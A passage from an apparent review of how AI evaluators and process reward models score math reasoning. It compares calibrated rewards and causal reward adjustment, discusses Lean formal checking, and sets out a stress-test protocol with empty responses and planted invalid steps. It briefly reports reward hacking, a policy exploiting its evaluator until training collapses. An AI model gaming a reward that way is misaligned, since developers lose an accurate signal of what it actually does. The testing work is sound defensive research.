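Here logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), and σ converts the result back into a probability.

The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on MATH problems with this score as the reward and compared it with other rewards.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge with the same base model | 75.5% |
| Calibrated score | 76.8% |
| Answer check | 76.9% |

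The calibrated score used no reference answers but did as well as an answer check, and the comparison with a random reward rules out training alone as the cause. The calibrated score's lead over the ordinary judge is within the margin of error, but it was closer to actual accuracy, with an average gap of 0.074 compared with 0.141 for the ordinary judge. The researchers saw no reward hacking, but they trained for only 100 steps, and in the experiments by Huang and colleagues the collapse came after about 450.

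Calibration doesn't show that an evaluator checks anything. If 60% of a set of solutions are correct, an evaluator that gives every one of them 0.6 is perfectly calibrated even if it reads none of them. The correction also keeps the scores in the same order when a is positive, so it can't help an evaluator tell a valid step from an invalid one.

The evaluator found first errors well, with a balanced F1 of 77.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 72.2 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B in the same test. But it scored 77.0 before calibration, so calibration contributed little to that result, which probably came from the base model and the training of its readout. Calibration was also weaker on hard problems. When the researchers trained only on problems that the model usually failed, the evaluator predicted a 28% chance of a correct answer on average, but 17% of the answers were correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor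 work for FuturixAI, the company that built the evaluator, and each training result comes from a single run.

Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, try to remove the influence of style from a PRM's scores. They break the PRM's internal activity into many separate features and look for those whose activity differs between wrong steps with high scores and all other steps. They then rescore each step with such a feature set to different values and average the results:

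adjusted score = Σ (score with the feature set to z) × (how often z occurs)

Suppose a feature is on in a quarter of all steps, and a step scores 0.9 with it on and 0.5 with it off. The step's adjusted score is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6, whether the feature was originally on or off. Guiding a search with the adjusted scores raised average accuracy from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K, across three solvers and two PRMs.

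Adjusting the selected features lowered the scores of bad steps by only about 0.04 on average, although adjusting randomly chosen features did almost nothing. In the paper's example, a step that requires x to be both at least 5 and at most −5 scored 0.973, and an average reduction would leave it above 0.93. The selection method also doesn't establish that the features represent style. A feature that is more active in wrong steps with high scores could instead represent a kind of mathematics that the PRM judges badly.

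### Letting a program check every step

Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. Each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and the program rejects an invalid step however well it reads. For example, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a 17-million-line proof of this 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The mathematician Levent Alpöge had found the proof with Anthropic's AI model Claude.

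A proof checker such as Lean guarantees only that the formal statement has been proved, so people still have to confirm that the statement means what they intended. For example, Lean treats plain numerals as natural numbers by default and rounds down when dividing them. Both 12/24 and 1/4 then equal 0, so Lean will accept a proof that 12/24 = 1/4 from someone who meant fractions but forgot to specify them.

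Experts can closely examine the statement of one famous theorem, but checking ordinary solutions formally would require translating every problem and step into a formal language, usually with another language model. That model could misread a step or supply a missing one, much as LLM judges fill gaps when they read proofs. Translation worked well in *LogicGraph*, but the steps of its puzzles are unusually explicit. Most reasoning has no formal version. For example, no set of axioms determines whether a patient's symptoms support a diagnosis or whether a contract permits a payment.

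Formal checking can still help train evaluators for informal text. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean to supervise verifiers that judge proofs written in ordinary language. The training labels are more reliable, but a language model still judges each new proof.

### Testing an evaluator before use

Evaluators still need testing even with these remedies, because evaluators with similar benchmark scores can miss very different kinds of errors. A basic test needs a few hundred solutions of the kind the evaluator will score, and the same prompt, scoring rule and cutoff as in real use.

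1. Submit empty responses, including blanks, punctuation and opening phrases, with many different questions. Record the worst acceptance rate for any one response as well as the average.
2. Pair sound solutions with the wrong questions. Use unrelated questions as well as questions with changed numbers, since a contradiction between numbers is easier to notice.
3. Plant one invalid step in each of a set of sound solutions, and carry its result through the later lines so that nothing contradicts it. Add natural errors if experts can label them, especially in solutions that reach the right answer.
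4. Score the same solutions intact, along with faithful paraphrases of them.
5. Report the false acceptance rate for each kind of flaw beside the false alarm rate on the intact solutions.

The sample has to be large enough to support the claim. An evaluator that accepts none of 300 empty responses could still have a true acceptance rate of about 1%.

The share of an evaluator's objections that are mistaken depends partly on how common errors are. If it misses 10% of wrong steps and flags 10% of sound ones, and 50 of 1,000 steps are wrong, it will flag 45 wrong steps and 95 sound ones, so about two-thirds of its objections will be mistaken.

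If the evaluator will supply a training reward, developers should repeat the tests during training, using responses from the model being trained, because rare exploits can quickly become common.
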